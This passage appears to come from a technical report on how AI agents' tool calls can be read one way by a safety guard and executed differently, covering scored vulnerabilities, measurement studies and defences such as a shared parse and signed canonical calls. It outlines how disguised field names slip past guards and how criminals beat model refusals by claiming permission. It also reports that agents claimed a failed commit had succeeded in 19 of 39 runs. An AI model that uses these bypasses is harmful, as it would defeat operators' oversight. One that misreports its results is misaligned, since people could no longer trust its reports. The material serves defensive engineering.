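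GitLab, another site that hosts software projects, allows a fairer comparison because it lists all three under version 3.1. The scores are 9.1 for *CVE-2026-27896* (2026), 8.6 for *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (2026) and 3.7 for *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026).

| Defect | Advisory | Repaired in | CVSS 4.0 rating | CVSS 3.1 score (GitLab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go SDK, letter case | 26 February 2026 | 1.3.1 | 7.0, high | 9.1, critical |
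| Go SDK, replacement decoder | 19 March 2026 | 1.4.1 | 8.2, high | 8.6, high |
| Envoy AI Gateway, rewriting | 19 May 2026 | 0.6.0 | Moderate | 3.7, low |

On the same scale, the gap between the letter-case defect and the gateway defect is even wider. It comes from a few judgements that assessors make before they calculate anything. When a defect's harm stays within the vulnerable program, version 3.1 adds an impact score to a score for ease of attack and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. The impact is

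6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

where C, I and A stand for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. For a defect that anyone can reach over a network without an account or a user's help, the ease of attack is 3.89 if the assessor considers the attack simple, and 2.22 if it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The last two rows of the next table recalculate the gateway's score with different judgements.

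| Assessment | Confidentiality | Integrity | Attack complexity | Impact | Ease | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDK letter case, as GitLab lists it | High | High | Low | 5.18 | 3.89 | 9.1 |
| Gateway, as GitLab lists it | None | Low | High | 1.41 | 2.22 | 3.7 |
| Gateway, if harm to integrity were high | None | High | High | 3.60 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Gateway, if the attack were also simple | None | High | Low | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 |

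Both changes are defensible. Running a forbidden tool in place of a permitted one could seriously harm integrity, depending on the tool. The attack on the gateway requires an earlier guard that reads the message differently, which is a reason to rate it as complex. But bypassing a guard through the SDK defect has the same requirement, and GitLab lists that attack as simple.

Other assessors disagree about the SDK as well. Red Hat also used version 3.1 but scored it 7.2 because it assumed low harm that spreads to other systems, while GitLab scored it 9.1 because it assumed high harm that doesn't spread. GitHub's two scores for the SDK differ in a similar way. GitHub put all the harm from the letter-case defect in connected systems but most of the harm from the follow-up in the SDK itself, although OSV describes nearly the same effects for both.

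CVSS rates what an attacker can do to the vulnerable program and, separately, to the systems around it. Parser disagreements are hard to score this way because neither program has to be harmful alone. The wrong session defect in agentgateway, which scored 8.1, also let a call run under a verdict meant for something else. But it needed no second product. The same gateway chose the rules and sent the call, so an assessor could judge the harm without guessing what a customer had installed.

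### The case for giving them low priority

Exploiting the SDK or gateway defects requires three conditions. The attacker must be able to shape the message itself, which is harder than influencing the model through a web page. The message must also pass through a guard that reads names differently from the program behind it, and the guard's decision must depend on the affected field. A tool server that accepts oddly written names is untidy, but without a separate guard the attacker has no check to bypass.

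The official record offers no sign of attacks either. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, marked exploitation of the letter-case defect as "none".

Attackers also seem to have easier methods. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's security research group, Talos, examined logs of prompts that criminals had typed into coding agents and chatbots. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. When a model did not immediately comply, the user most often just claimed to have permission, and that usually worked. A company with limited staff could reasonably address those simple deceptions before differences in how two parsers treat a field name.

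### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

CISA rated exploitation of the defect as "none" on 26 February, about 16 hours after the record was published, and hadn't changed the entry by September. CISA defines "none" as no evidence of active exploitation and no public demonstration at the time of analysis. Doyensec's demonstration of the gateway defect, which relied partly on the SDK's behaviour, became public in May, so the rating may no longer fit that definition. In the same entry, CISA judged that attackers could automate exploitation.

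Successful attacks would also be hard to notice. In Doyensec's test, the guard logged a permitted call and the tool server logged an ordinary call to a different tool, with no error in either log. An investigator would have to compare the two logs, and few operators have a reason to do so while everything seems to be working.

How much the absence of reports should reassure anyone depends on how likely an attack is to be noticed. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has exploited the defect, and that such an attack would come to light 90% of the time. If nothing comes to light, the probability falls to

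(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If an attack would come to light only 10% of the time, the probability barely moves:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9.1%.

The figures are invented, but they show why a lack of reports is weaker evidence that no attacks have occurred for this kind of defect than for one that crashes a server. A lack of reports isn't evidence of hidden attacks either. People would still notice some of the consequences, because a customer whose trip disappears will complain, although the airline may then blame the model.

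The criminals in the Talos study used AI tools themselves to write malicious software or look for vulnerabilities, and they were hindered mostly by the model's refusals. They had no need to get a disguised call past a separate guard, so the study doesn't measure how well guards stop such calls. The sample also favours careless people, because the researchers found the logs after attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

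Some of the people in those logs were skilled and used AI to find previously unknown vulnerabilities, while others needed only a published one. Talos describes an operator with modest programming skills who used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. Axios reports that the system scanned 9,180 machines and took data from 54 of them. Anyone who finds an old version of a gateway still running could use an advisory about it in the same way.

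Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that companies shouldn't trust the guardrails built into models and should build their own. If they do, their security will depend more on separate guards, and attackers who now succeed with a simple lie will have more reason to look for differences between parsers.

Updating the SDK and the gateway takes much less work than finding out whether anyone has exploited them, so the low scores are a poor reason to delay. How urgent the update is depends on the system. An airline with no guard in front of its gateway can treat it as routine. But if such a guard is all that stops an agent from cancelling strangers' bookings, the defect is as serious as having no guard.

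## How often do calls change when nobody is attacking?

A tool call can change on its way to the executor even when the model wrote it correctly and nobody is trying to deceive the guard. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happened to shell commands in programmers' everyday work with coding agents, mostly on Windows. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz examined the schemas of public tools and found that many let two programs complete the same call differently.

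### What counts as a change

Yang and colleagues say a path has intent-execution correspondence when every hop receives the action that the model's call denotes. "Intent" here means the call as written, not what the user wanted. If the model writes a command with the wrong syntax and the shell receives it unaltered, the path still has intent-execution correspondence, because the model introduced the error.

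For a shell command, the action consists of the program, its arguments in order, the operators that join commands, the working directory, the relevant environment settings and any input the program reads. For a structured tool such as `cancel_reservation`, the action consists of the values passed to the tool's parameters. The first divergence is the lowest *i* at which the received action *rᵢ* differs from the intended action *a*.

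Yang and colleagues tested ten agent frameworks and found changes at three of the five hops on a shell command's path.

| *i* | Hop | What happens there | Changes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool serialization | The framework writes the arguments as text | None |
| 2 | Host wrapper | A wrapper program passes the command to a shell | Long commands lose their end, and pairs of backslashes become single ones |
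| 3 | Shell parse | The shell splits the command into words | Some commands stop at the first line break |
| 4 | Process interface | The operating system hands the words to the target program | Quotation marks disappear, and arguments split or go missing |
| 5 | Target parser | The program interprets its arguments | None |

A divergence is silent if the result the agent gets back contains no error flag and no message about parsing or quoting. The guard has then approved one action and the executor has run another, and nothing prompts anyone to compare them.

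### Recording what a hop received

Yang and colleagues test old commands with a witness, a piece of code that reports what a hop received and executes nothing. The rest of the path stays the same. Rerunning the commands themselves could delete files, and a second run would start from a different state. The witness for Bash, a common Linux shell, is a startup file that Bash loads before it runs a command, so the witness receives the command after the wrapper has handled it. For the process interface, a probe replaces the target program and records the list of arguments it receives.

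Yang and colleagues decide whether the action has changed by comparing how the receiver's own parser reads the text sent and the text received. In Bash, for example, 'fix bug' in single quotation marks and "fix bug" in double quotation marks are the same argument, so swapping one for the other isn't a change.

This rule gave the same answer as two human annotators on all 115 pairs of texts where the annotators agreed. Plain string comparison and a language model that read the same texts each wrongly reported a change in 15 of the 35 unchanged pairs.

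### Eleven weeks of shell commands

The main data are 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made in 261 sessions. Six developers at one company ran these sessions over eleven weeks as part of their normal work. The commands went through Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, or PowerShell 5.1, a Microsoft shell.

The researchers concentrated on exposed calls, whose text contains something the path might alter. A Bash call is exposed if it has a pair of backslashes, an embedded block of text (a heredoc) or at least 1,000 characters. No Bash call outside this group changed when they replayed it. The share of changed calls therefore depends heavily on the denominator:

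| What happened | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Bash call changed | 902 | 7,491 exposed Bash calls | 12.0% |
| A Bash call changed | 902 | 32,259 Bash calls of any kind | 2.8% |
| A PowerShell call changed | 297 | 4,491 exposed PowerShell calls | 6.6% |
| A call in either shell changed | 1,199 | 47,828 shell calls of any kind | 2.5% |
| The wrong action ran with no reported error | 535 | 663 Bash calls with altered backslashes | 80.7% |

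The 663 calls in the last row are those that ran before the company installed the researchers' repair.

The true rates are somewhat higher, because the replay used the shortest wrapper each framework generates. In the real sessions, longer wrappers altered another 231 calls, which would raise the overall share from 2.5% to 3.0%.

Altered backslashes often go unnoticed because the result can still be valid. Many programming languages use two backslashes to represent one, so removing one can turn a search pattern or file path into a different pattern or path. In the same set of changed Bash calls, shortened commands were easier to notice because all 11 that ran without the repair failed with an error.

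Even a low rate per call affects most long sessions. If changes struck Bash calls independently at a rate of 2.8%, a session with 100 of them would contain at least one changed call with probability

1 − (1 − 0.028)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 94%.

Of the 27 sessions with at least 100 Bash calls, 23 (85%) contained at least one changed call. That share is lower than expected if changes were spread evenly across calls, which suggests that they cluster in certain sessions, perhaps because some tasks involve many backslashes.

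Yang and colleagues did not apply a security policy to these calls, so the data don't show how often the alterations would have changed a guard's decision. A damaged search pattern probably wouldn't change the result of a rule about deleting files, but a damaged file path could.

### Why the model gets the blame

A transcript doesn't show what the shell received, and when a changed command fails, the error message appears to describe the model's own text. Yang and colleagues tested how often this misleads a reader by using *Who&When*, a published method in which a language model reads the record of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible. From the production sessions, they took 102 failures on which two human annotators agreed. The judge that read each record in one go blamed the model for 97 of them (95.1%). The annotators attributed 56 to the path, and the judge identified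 none of these. Two other versions of the judge blamed the path more often, but they agreed with the annotators little more than chance would predict.

The researchers' procedure found 54 of the 56 failures and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path. It first has the shell parse the model's text without running it. If the text doesn't parse, the model made the mistake. If it does, the procedure sends the text through the witness, and any change in the action indicates that the path caused the failure. If the text arrives unchanged but starts another interpreter, the failure occurred in that later step.

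Of all 426 Bash and Python parse errors in the sessions, the procedure attributed 306 (72%) to the path, 84 to the model and 36 to a later interpreter. These counts are a better guide to how often the path is at fault than the 56 failures, because the researchers sampled those separately from each of the procedure's verdicts. The counts exclude other kinds of failure, such as a program that doesn't pass its tests.

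The judges also ran on Qwen2.5-72B, now an old model. A newer one might recognise some of these problems from the error message, but it would still not have the text the shell received.

The misleading message also leads the agent to rewrite a correct command. In one experiment, 13 models had to save a change in Git with a commit message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the path altered it. Only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended commit message, and in 19 the agent reported success anyway. In the production sessions, the path caused 306 failures, and agents recovered from 162 of them by trying again. Each call that finally succeeded used 3.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as one clean request. The guard also has to judge each retry as another call.

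### Deliver the call unaltered or refuse it

Adding more quotation marks or backslashes may only move a change in the call to the next parser, because a hop alters a call by parsing it. When Yang and colleagues introduced 30 artificial faults that changed a call, requoting every argument repaired only 3.

Their own tool, INTACT, sends the call through a channel that the faulty hop doesn't parse. For Claude Code's Bash tool, it saves the command in a file and has Bash load the file. If no channel can carry the call as written, INTACT blocks it and returns the reason to the agent. It repaired 17 of the 30 artificial faults and blocked the calls affected by the other 13.

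The researchers also built a benchmark from changes they had observed in real use. Many of its tasks come in pairs that differ in one piece of text, and only one version's text triggers a change. A pair counts as lost if the agent passes the version without the trigger but fails the version with it. For 360 lost pairs, the researchers repaired the path and replayed the agents' recorded actions without letting the model choose new ones.

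A call had changed on the path in 173 of these pairs, and the repair rescued 137 of them (79.2%). It rescued none of the 187 pairs in which no call had changed, so the gain came from repairing the path. Those 187, more than half of the lost pairs, failed for other reasons. Of the 36 changed pairs that stayed lost, 22 failed at an action that no hop had altered. In another 12, the agent had given up after a misleading error, so the recording contained nothing more to repair.

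One faulty hop can also hide another. One PowerShell path altered calls at both the host wrapper and the process interface, causing 69 pairs to fail. Repairing only the process interface fixed none of them, repairing only the wrapper fixed 31, and repairing both fixed all 69. A developer who fixes one hop therefore has to test the whole path again, as the maintainers of the MCP library for Go learned when they replaced its decoder.

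After INTACT moves a command into a file, a guard that reads the rewritten call gets only an instruction to load that file. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the framework's permission rules to the original command. In the production sessions, INTACT moved 3,577 calls into files, including all 227 that would otherwise have changed, and added a median of 4 milliseconds per call.

Claude Code's developers have since adopted a similar rule for long commands. According to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects release announcements, a release from early December made Claude Code on Windows either deliver long Bash commands whole or refuse them, at least for users on the Pro and Max plans. The entry doesn't mention backslashes. According to the entry, a setting also keeps each command in one piece for tools that match command lines, but long commands may fail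 with it on. Some administrators may therefore have to choose between delivering long commands reliably and letting a check read them.

### Beyond one company's Windows computers

All the exposed Bash calls came from 39 sessions, so a few programmers' habits could strongly affect the 12.0% figure. Yang and colleagues also replayed Windows sessions from two developers outside the company. They found the same kinds of change, all silent, in 5 of 605 exposed calls (about 1%) and 2 of 52 (about 4%). The problem occurs elsewhere too, but the company's rate may be unusually high.

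On Linux, whether commands changed depended on how the framework started the shell. Commands that the framework passed to Bash as a single argument arrived unchanged in all 4,012 calls by nine developers and in another 161,214 calls from the external developers. Changes occurred only when a framework processed the command before Bash parsed it. For example, some frameworks type commands into an interactive shell, where features meant to help people type can alter the text. In public records of agents that work this way, an error typical of such changes appears in 1,532 of 113,674 runs, compared with none of the 90,036 runs by agents that pass the command directly.

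A Linux command can also pass through a second shell, for instance on its way to another computer. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 56 small Bash tasks. The researchers ran each model's replies directly, then through one additional parser without adjusting the quotation marks. The success rate fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points in all eight model configurations. Losses were nearly identical with a real program for running commands on remote computers.

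These figures show that valid commands can break on Linux too, but they don't estimate how often commands fail in practice, because 42 of the 56 tasks deliberately contain difficult text. Developers also can't rely on exit codes, the numbers programs use to report success or failure, because between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failed runs returned the code for success.

The two studies got different results when they told models what path their commands would take. Six of the eight configurations in QuoteBench recovered between 30.4 and 60.7 points when the instructions described the additional parser. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a similar description brought little or no improvement, and on one of the PowerShell paths the models passed fewer tasks than without it. Better models may explain part of the difference, since Yang and colleagues used three older open-weight models, while the configurations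 that recovered in QuoteBench included recent commercial ones. Even a better model needs to know the path, and the person who writes its instructions may not know it.

The share of users on the measured path is also changing, because Anthropic no longer requires Git Bash for Claude Code on Windows. The program uses PowerShell if Bash is missing. PowerShell changed calls less often in the production sessions, but it did so at a different hop, so a repair designed for Git Bash wouldn't help.

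Shell commands matter most for coding agents. *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found that Bash commands made up 56.9% of the tool calls by Claude and Codex in the records it analysed. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined more than 3,800 public bug reports about three coding agents and traced 25% to the stage where commands run. That 25% covers every kind of fault at that stage, so it doesn't show how often the path altered a command. An airline's booking agent may never use a shell, and its calls are more likely to differ because of a tool's schema.

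### Defaults that one program fills in and another doesn't

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 MCP servers. The servers are six official reference servers and the 100 most-used servers in Smithery, a public registry. As the registry publishes them, all of these schemas let a call include undeclared top-level fields, and hardly any state which version of JSON Schema they use. Only 10.7% of the tools declare a default value, but 60.4% of the servers have at least one such tool.

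To find out how much these choices matter, each of the 4,693 distinct schemas was checked with two validators under two versions of JSON Schema. A call that omitted the fields with defaults was also compared with a copy in which a program had filled them in. Of the schemas, 558 (11.9%) produced different arguments or verdicts. The validators disagreed about whether 17 of these schemas were themselves valid, and the other 541 differed because of defaults.

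As in the earlier hotel-booking example, a guard that reads the call before a program fills in the default for an omitted field has no value to check. Models often omit such fields. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz had six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each make 40 calls to a tool with one optional field. Five of the models left it out every time, or in 200 of the 240 calls. OpenAI's strict mode, which constrains the model's output to the schema, always produced complete calls. The result comes from one small test tool, and a model might include an optional field more often if the user's request mentioned it.

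An omitted default causes a mismatch only if the guard or the executor fills it in and the other doesn't. The survey shows how many tools make this possible, and the experiment suggests that models will often omit values that have defaults. Neither measures how many deployed guards and executors treat defaults differently, so the 11.9% is a share of schemas at risk, not a rate of altered calls. Developers can remove the mismatch by filling in the defaults before the guard reads the call and passing the completed call to the executor. Some designs that parse each call only once do this.

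### Can one registry stand for the rest?

Popular servers may be better maintained than others. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) tested this with the official MCP registry, which listed 24,135 servers in August 2026. Afsar drew 400 at random from the servers that users install on their own computers as JavaScript packages. Only 48.8% of them started and completed the opening exchange of messages, compared with 66.7% of 24 hand-picked popular and reference servers.

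Guards also had less information about the tools in the random sample. MCP lets a tool carry optional hints, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. These hints were missing from 58.8% of the tools in the random sample, compared with 41.5% in the hand-picked set. None of the 2,766 tools on the servers that started had a fatal error in its schema. Invalid schemas seem to be rare, and most of the disagreements in the Smithery survey also came from valid schemas that left a choice open.

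Afsar did not count defaults or undeclared fields, so his results can't show whether the 11.9% would be higher or lower in a random sample. A less careful developer might forget to forbid extra fields, but might also never declare a default. Popular servers may even be the better sample for estimating how many calls are at risk, since agents presumably use them more. But the survey counts each distinct schema once, and a single busy tool could receive more calls than hundreds of others combined. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by requesting the tool list from each connected server and checking which schemas declare defaults.

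## How can the checked call be made the same as the executed call?

Filling in a call's omitted defaults before the guard reads it removes the mismatch they cause. Other mismatches need other remedies. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, starting with rejecting suspicious messages and ending with parsing each call only once. The weaker ones leave the executor to parse the original message again, so the guard's verdict applies to the executed call only if both programs parse the message the same way.

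### Refusing calls with more than one reading

The simplest remedy is to reject ambiguous messages, as the JSON standards allow. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend rejecting repeated names, names that differ only in letter case, null characters in names, and numbers that the program cannot read and write back unchanged. The number 9007199254740993 from the earlier example fails this last test in double precision.

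The parser has to reject repeated names, because a guard can't detect them after an ordinary parser has discarded one of the values. Go's newer JSON package rejects repeated names and matches letter case exactly by default. When the researchers also set it to refuse unknown fields, it rejected all 22 of their test inputs with repeated or disguised names.

A strict parser protects only against the ambiguities that someone has thought to list. It also doesn't help a guard that searches the raw text for a forbidden word, because the word can be written with escapes. Escapes are valid JSON that every parser decodes the same way, so a strict parser accepts them.

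### Closing the schema

A closed schema rejects any field it doesn't declare. None of the tools in the Smithery survey had one, so operators have to close their own approved copies of the schemas. The guard should use the approved copy rather than the schema the tool server currently advertises, because the server could otherwise get a new field accepted by adding it to its schema. In tests where the server's schema declared a field that the approved copy lacked, closing the approved copy made the guard deny all 207 calls that contained the field.

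Schemas can also express rules that connect several fields. In Caldeira's bank-transfer demonstration, a transfer must be either internal or a wire transfer, so a call can't mix the fields of both, and any amount above 10,000 requires an approval code. Complex schemas bring their own risks, so Caldeira advises that validators should limit schema depth and validation time, and must not automatically fetch parts of a schema from outside addresses.

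Even a closed schema can't catch a repeated name, because the validator receives only the data that its own parser has kept.

### Constraining what the model writes

Some providers offer a strict mode, which applies the schema while the model writes. A model produces text one token at a time, and the provider's software excludes every token that would break the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that expects a number of passengers. Without strict mode, the model might write the word "two" or the text "2", but with it the argument is always the number 2.

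OpenAI's strict mode requires a closed schema in which every field is mandatory. A developer can still make an argument effectively optional by allowing null as its value. The model then writes null instead of leaving the field out, which is why strict mode produced complete calls in the experiment on defaults. But the guard and the tool must still interpret null the same way. In the hotel example, one program might treat a null number of nights as seven while another treats it as an error.

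Strict mode can also be off without the developer noticing. OpenAI's Responses interface tries to convert each schema to the strict form. If it can't, it falls back to best effort and marks the tool `strict: false` in its response. The older Chat Completions interface uses best effort unless the developer asks for strict mode. A refusal, or a response cut off at the token limit, may also not match the schema, according to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that Gemini and OpenAI's strict mode rejected every request whose schema used `oneOf`, the keyword Caldeira uses to separate internal transfers from wire transfers.

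Strict mode also doesn't affect what happens after the provider sends the message, so a gateway can still alter the call. AWS keeps a schema check next to the tool even with strict mode on, to cover facts the model can't know and relationships between fields.

### Checking where the call runs

A check inside the tool's process can read the arguments after the tool has decoded them, so nothing can alter the call between the check and execution. Klein placed his defence against request smuggling inside the web server's process for a similar reason. In Caldeira's demonstration, the tool server validates the arguments before they reach the ledger, which then applies the bank's rules again.

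A late check can also use current facts. The host program in *LEANGUARD* (2026) takes a snapshot of the tool's database and derives the facts the policy needs from it. The model therefore can't satisfy a rule by claiming that a customer has agreed to something. For reservation 4WQ150, such a check would look up the owner in the airline's records.

Facts may change while a call waits for approval. *HGC* (2026) therefore separates deciding to allow an action from sending it, and rechecks the agent's authority immediately before sending. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an approval lapses if the target, a value, the state of the task or the adapter has changed. If someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorises the payment.

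Repeated calls need separate protection. If a connection fails during a payment, the agent may not know whether the money has moved, and a second attempt could pay twice. *LEANGUARD* records each admitted call before the tool runs, which prevents a single-use operation from running again while its outcome is unknown. *Agenra* (2026) proves that at most one dispatch can use a permit issued for one exact call, even if the tool fails. The proof assumes that every call passes through the check, that the system processes permits one step at a time, and that the permit issuer is trustworthy. A failed call uses up its permit, so another attempt needs a new approval.

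Checking at the executor works less well for rules about the whole session, because a tool server may not have information about which customer the agent is serving or which documents the agent has read. Rules spread over many executors are also harder to manage than rules in one guard, and an operator usually can't install a check on another company's server. The check must also use the arguments as the tool decoded them, because parsing the message separately can produce different arguments, even within one process.

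### Parsing the call once

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz propose a shared parse, in which one program parses the call and both the guard and the executor use the result. Suppose the airline's approved schema for `cancel_reservation` also has an optional field, `send_receipt`, that defaults to true, and the model adds an undeclared field, `reason`.

| Step | The arguments afterwards |
|---|---|
| The model's text arrives | Text: `{"reservation_id":"4WQ150","reason":"change of plans"}` |
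| 1. Parse the text | An object with `reservation_id` and `reason` |
| 2. Keep only the approved fields | An object with `reservation_id` |
| 3. Fill in the defaults | An object with `reservation_id` = "4WQ150" and `send_receipt` = true |
| 4. Let the guard decide | The same object, with the verdict "allow" |
| 5. Run the tool | The same object |

In OpenAI's format, the first step covers both the message and the arguments string inside it. Providers can stream the arguments in pieces, and some parsers turn an unfinished call into a valid one with different values, so the program should wait for the event that marks the end of the arguments.

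The second step applies at every level, including nested objects. Removing an undeclared field keeps the guard and the executor in agreement, but the call may no longer do what the model requested. If the model added a field requesting only a preview, removing it would turn the preview into a real cancellation, and the customer could lose a trip even though the guard had checked the call that ran. For actions that are hard to undo, a closed schema that rejects the call is safer, because the model receives an error showing that the tool has no preview.

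In the fourth step, a guard that searches text receives text generated from the object instead of the model's original text. A guard with a canonical schema still needs an adapter, which now translates the completed object. Parsing once doesn't stop that adapter from dropping the reservation number, so information loss remains a separate problem.

Nothing may change the object between the fourth and fifth steps. A framework could enforce this by making the object read-only before the safety check runs.

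In symbols, let *b* be the bytes that arrive and P the parser. K keeps the approved fields and F fills in the defaults. The guard decides on

c = F(K(P(*b*)))

and the executor runs *r* = c. If the guard forwards the original bytes instead, the executor runs D₂(*b*), its own reading of them, which may differ from c however carefully the guard prepared its copy.

### Sending the approved call over a network

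When the executor runs on another computer, the approved object has to be turned back into bytes for the executor to parse. This second parse is safe only if the bytes can be read in only one way. The guard should therefore discard the original message and write a new one from the object it approved, much as HTTP-Normalizer does for web requests.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published as RFC 8785, define a single way to write a JSON value. Each name appears once, the names follow a fixed order, and there are no spaces between the parts. Every string and number has one spelling. The airline's call, together with its ID, becomes:

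```json
{"arguments":{"reservation_id":"4WQ150","send_receipt":true},"call_id":"call_01","name":"cancel_reservation"}
```

The scheme requires numbers to fit double precision and programs to put larger ones in strings. It does not change the characters within strings, so the two Unicode forms of "é" remain different.

The guard then adds a message authentication code, a short value computed from the message and a secret key that it shares with the executor. If *m* is the message and *k* the key, the guard sends *m* and

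s = MAC(*k*, *m*).

The executor recomputes the code from the bytes it received and refuses the call if the result isn't *s*. It does this before parsing, so its parser never handles a message that someone altered on the way. Without the key, nobody can in practice produce a valid code for a different message.

The canonical form and the code solve different problems. A code over the model's original message would only confirm that the bytes hadn't changed, so the guard and the executor could still interpret them differently. The canonical form prevents different interpretations, but it can't stop a gateway from replacing the call with a different canonical one.

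The code also covers the call's ID, so an approval for one call can't be used for another. A model can request several calls in one response, and the framework uses the IDs to match verdicts and results to calls. In the design by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, the executor protects its results in the same way, and the model receives a result only if the result belongs to a call that the agent made.

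### How the design performed

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested their defences assuming that an attacker knows how each one works. They generated 7,412 inputs by varying the names, values and numbers in a call. The shared parse let none of them through in six pairings of guard and executor. For one pairing, they also report how many inputs made the wrong action run under weaker defences.

| Defence | Inputs that ran the wrong action, of 7,412 |
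|---|---|
| None | 361 |
| Validating against the schema | 352 |
| Checking once but forwarding the original bytes | 361 |
| Shared parse | 0 |

Only 361 of the 7,412 inputs were harmful in that pairing without a defence, so 361 is the better measure of how hard the test was. Validating against the schema stopped nine of the 361, and checking once without changing what the executor received stopped none.

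The researchers also tried parsing each message with two different parsers and rejecting it if the results differed. This catches an ambiguity only when those two parsers disagree, and each of the two pairs they tested missed at least one kind. A guard's developer could include a copy of the executor's parser in the comparison, but would then have to update the copy whenever the executor's parser changed.

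They then removed parts of the shared parse one at a time.

| Part removed | What got through |
|---|---|
| Dropping undeclared fields | 48 of 7,412 inputs, with one executor |
| Dropping them inside nested objects | 48 of 7,412 nested inputs, with one executor |
| Parsing JSON text held in an argument | Up to 148 of 7,412 inputs, depending on the executor |
| The authentication code | All 14 changes made in transit, with five of six executors |

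The design blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls that six commercial models had written for four tools, though it filled in a missing default in 200 of them. This result matters as much as the first, because users would soon abandon a defence that blocked useful calls.

The counts don't give a rate for real attacks, because the researchers wrote both the inputs and the defence. The reasoning behind the design is stronger evidence, since within one process there is no second interpretation of the call to exploit. The tests mainly show that the program implements the design correctly and that each part is necessary.

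### What the design leaves to the operator

The tested version doesn't check types. If the schema calls for a number and the model writes text, the guard and the executor both receive the same text, but the tool may fail or convert it in its own way. This leniency probably helps explain why the design blocked no ordinary calls, and an operator who adds type checks should expect some rejections. The tested version also ignores `oneOf` and `anyOf`, so it can't enforce rules such as Caldeira's separation of transfers.

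Some tools accept JSON text inside a string argument and parse it later. The shared parse can include that text only if the operator has marked the argument in the approved schema. In the Smithery survey, the descriptions of 24 tools included such an argument, but none marked it in machine-readable form. An operator would have to find these arguments by reading the documentation.

Other languages embedded in strings have the same problem, but this remedy isn't available for them. Shell commands still need a measure such as INTACT for the later hops.

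Anyone who holds the key can approve a call, so both the guard and the executor have to keep it secret. A valid message can also arrive twice, with a correct authentication code both times, so the executor has to record which messages it has already run. The single-use permits described above serve this purpose.

The network version also needs an executor that checks the code, which a third-party MCP server may not do. An operator can still send such a server the canonical call, which removes the original ambiguities, but the message could still be changed in transit.

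### Strict or tolerant?

Every defence so far rejects or rewrites something that a more tolerant program would have accepted. Engineers have argued for decades about how tolerant programs should be. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue against tolerance on behalf of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the Internet's technical standards.

Thomson and Schinazi describe a cycle in which programs accept an error, other programs come to depend on it, and new programs have to copy it. For example, some servers broke off encrypted connections if the opening message ended in an empty field. Those servers were so common that the programs connecting to them had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug. They observe that in widely used protocols, it tends to be the case that either most programs reject errors and new ones have to comply with the standard,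 or most accept errors and new ones have to accept them too.

Early programs have the most influence on which state a protocol reaches, so developers of MCP software have a reason to be strict now. Thomson and Schinazi add that the harm is greatest where security depends on agreement about what a message means. Security depends on this kind of agreement between a guard and an executor.

They acknowledge that their advice applies only where people can update the software. The board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the advice fits every situation.

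One of their own examples shows that strictness can fail because people work around a rule when rejecting a message is too disruptive. The standard for BGP, the protocol networks use to tell one another where to send traffic, required a network to reset the whole session after an invalid message. Many operators ignored the rule and used milder responses. A later standard adopted those responses and specified one for each kind of error.

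Agents lose performance to near misses, which are calls that are almost right. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) measured this loss on BFCL, a benchmark that scores the exact form of tool calls. Its system, PRISM, can rewrite the model's instructions and add software that repairs calls before they reach the tool. A typical repair renames an argument from `expression` to `math_expression`, the name the tool expects. Better instructions alone raised the score by 5.8 percentage points, while the full system raised it by 14.2.

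A strict check without repairs would have refused many of those calls. But the score depends on the form of the calls, and models can often correct a rejected call, so the result doesn't show how often a rejection would have made a real task fail.

### Repair first, then check

The two sides' arguments apply to different points on the path, so a framework can satisfy both by tolerating mistakes in the model's text and being strict about everything after the repair. Thomson and Schinazi accept some flexibility where people write the input, as with web pages. A model's text is similar because it contains small mistakes that no developer can fix one by one. There is less reason to tolerate mistakes in messages between programs, because a developer can correct the program that writes them.

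In the shared parse, repairing the call and filling in defaults should therefore both happen before the guard decides. Let *x* be the call that the model wrote and ρ(*x*) the repaired call that runs. If the guard checked *x* instead, its verdict would carry over to ρ(*x*) only if the policy gives both calls the same answer, V(*x*) = V(ρ(*x*)), and no one would have checked that.

Software can safely make a repair that has only one possible result, such as correcting a known misspelling of an argument's name. Anything that requires a guess should go back to the model. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) describes a validator that returns a list of specific errors. The model then gets the faulty call, a short description of the tool, and one attempt at a repair. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models, uses a similar loop with up to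 three retries by default. Each new attempt has to go through the parser and the guard again.

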